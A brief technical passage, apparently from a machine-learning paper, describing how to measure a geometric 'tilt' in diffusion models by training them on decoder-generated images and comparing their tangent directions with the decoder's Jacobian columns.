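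One can measure the tilt itself using generated images, as with a second GAN or VAE. One trains the diffusion model on images from a decoder, with the same architecture, number of images and noise levels as for the real data, and compares its tangent directions with the columns of the decoder's Jacobian.
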